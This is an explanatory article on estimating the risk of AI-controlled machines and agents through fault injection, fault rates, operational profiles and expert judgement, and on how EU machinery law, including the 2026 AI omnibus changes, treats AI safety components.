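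A network's learned errors are similar, but the situations that trigger them are harder to describe. Retraining may remove some of these errors and add others, so a rate measured on one version may be wrong for the next.

For software agents, the missing number is often the rate at which tools return false results. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents passed on 68% of false search results on average. An agent that does the same and makes 1,000 searches a day would pass on about 0.7 false results daily if one result in 1,000 is false, and about 7 if one in 100 is. The injection runs can't show which of these two error rates is closer to the real one.

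Faults that nobody has listed also lack an estimated rate. Critics of a nuclear reactor study raised this objection, worrying about scenarios the analysts had not thought of. In response, Kaplan and Garrick propose adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. For example, if a fleet has driven 10 million hours without an unlisted kind of failure, the combined rate of all such failures is probably below 3 × 10^−7 an hour. An injection campaign could not have supplied this bound, which comes from experience on the road.

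*Concept* (Grimmeisen, Sautter and Morozov, 2024) proposes a way to assess the risk of a robot arm whose AI controller is a black box. Software would monitor the arm in simulation and identify its skills, such as picking up a test tube or carrying it. For each skill, it would build a fault tree from the components in use, then join the trees in a Markov chain. The data are uneven, because experts supply failure probabilities only for the hardware. For the software parts, the researchers plan to inject faults such as bit flips and noise, using reinforcement learning to find the sequences that lead to failure.

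Injection could improve the hardware side of such a model too. If a skill has no redundant components, the proposed fault tree counts it as failed whenever any component fails. But a gripper motor might cut out during one carry in a million, and injection might show that the tube falls in only 30% of these cases. The probability of dropping the tube for this reason would then be 3 × 10^−7 per carry instead of 10^−6.

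### Failures without an injected fault

The risk sum leaves out failures that occur when nothing is broken. Dong and colleagues estimate these for classifiers as the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. "Random" here means drawn from the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Simplified, the method divides the possible inputs into small cells and calculates

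*pmi = sum over all cells of P(input falls in the cell) × P(error given the cell)*

They estimate the error in each cell with robustness tests, which check how the classifier responds to small changes in an input. They have tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, among other cases.

The formula resembles the risk sum without the fault rate. Both depend on the operational profile, meaning how often each situation arises, and this profile changes when a robot moves from a bright warehouse to a dim one. But an operational profile is easier to measure than the rate of a rare fault, because every hour of normal use adds data.

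The risk from faults should be estimated alongside the risk from the detector's ordinary mistakes. Suppose those mistakes cause a dangerous failure once in 100,000 hours, or 10^−5 per hour. The stuck speed sensor, at 2 × 10^−8 per hour, then adds only 0.2%, so even a perfect safeguard against it would barely reduce the total risk. An injection campaign alone would not show this, because it measures only the risk that faults add.

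### Expert judgement in place of data

Murray and colleagues have even less data to work with. They model the risks of general-purpose AI, such as its use in cyberattacks, and calculate risk as how often a chain of events begins, times the probability that it runs to its end, times the harm. For cyberattacks, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. If 10 groups each made 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeeded and each success did $2 million in damage, the expected damage would be $2 million a year.

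Most of these numbers come from experts, who give a most likely value and a range for each. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a distribution of annual damage. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI, then ask how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would add. They acknowledge that data on actual harm are too scarce to validate such risk models properly, and don't claim that the method works for diffuse effects such as job losses.

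Kaplan and Garrick would accept this use of judgement. They reserve "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and use "probability" for a degree of belief, and argue that when data are insufficient, one can only use probability. In their terms, an injection campaign measures a frequency, while the fault rate that engineers multiply it by is often a probability.

Engineers could therefore ask experts for a range of fault rates. If the experts put the rate for the stuck sensor between 10^−7 and 10^−5 an hour, the 2% failure share gives between 2 × 10^−9 and 2 × 10^−7 failures an hour. Even this wide range is enough to show that the car meets an acceptable limit of 10^−6 for this fault. If the limit is 10^−8, whether the car meets it depends on which fault rate is correct, and more injections can't determine that.

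Some safety engineers would rather not quantify risk. Morozov and colleagues report that users of STPA tend to criticise quantitative risk assessment because its results can be badly wrong and may mislead people who rely on them. STPA users prefer to identify the dangerous scenarios and deal with each one, whatever its probability.

### What machinery makers have to do

Neither ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, nor European law requires a numerical failure rate for industrial machines. ISO 12100 describes risk assessment as a cycle. The manufacturer sets out the machine's limits, including its intended use, foreseeable misuse and lifespan, then identifies hazards. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates the severity and probability of harm, compares the risk with acceptance criteria, reduces it if necessary and repeats the process. According to Morozov and colleagues,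 the estimates can be quantitative or qualitative, so a rating such as "serious but unlikely" is possible.

Fault injection can reveal hazards that a team working from a checklist would miss, and it can test a protective measure once the team has added one. However, the probability needed to estimate risk has to come from another source.

European Union law requires the manufacturer to assess risks before selling a machine. The current Machinery Directive and the Machinery Regulation that replaces it on 20 January 2027 both contain this duty. Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023) also lays down how machines must respond to certain failures, and engineers could turn several of these requirements into injection tests:

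| Requirement | Possible injection |
|---|---|
| An interrupted or fluctuating power supply or network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation | Delay or drop the controller's messages while the arm is moving |
| In such an event, nothing the machine is holding may fall or be ejected | Cut the power while the gripper holds a load |
| If part of a protective device fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start | Disconnect one sensor of a light barrier that detects people |

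These requirements set no acceptable rate, so a single reproducible failure violates them.

In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (2026) changed the rules for AI in machinery. The detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines will no longer apply directly through the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives examples of AI that affects machine safety, such as a vision system that detects people, and cautions that the change's effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

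The omnibus did not change the January 2027 date. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups had asked to delay only the cybersecurity provisions until December 2027, but the omnibus contains no such delay.

Few machines are likely to face the high-risk requirements at first. According to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI in a machine is high-risk only if it protects people or property, or could endanger them by failing, and the machine also belongs to a category for which the regulation provides for outside assessment. AI that only makes a machine faster or more convenient doesn't count. The European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists six categories for which outside assessment is compulsory, including safety components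 that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve.

The new requirements must also reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. If manufacturers record how often sensors stick and messages arrive late, and what accidents follow, they could gradually collect the fault rates that fault injection can't provide.
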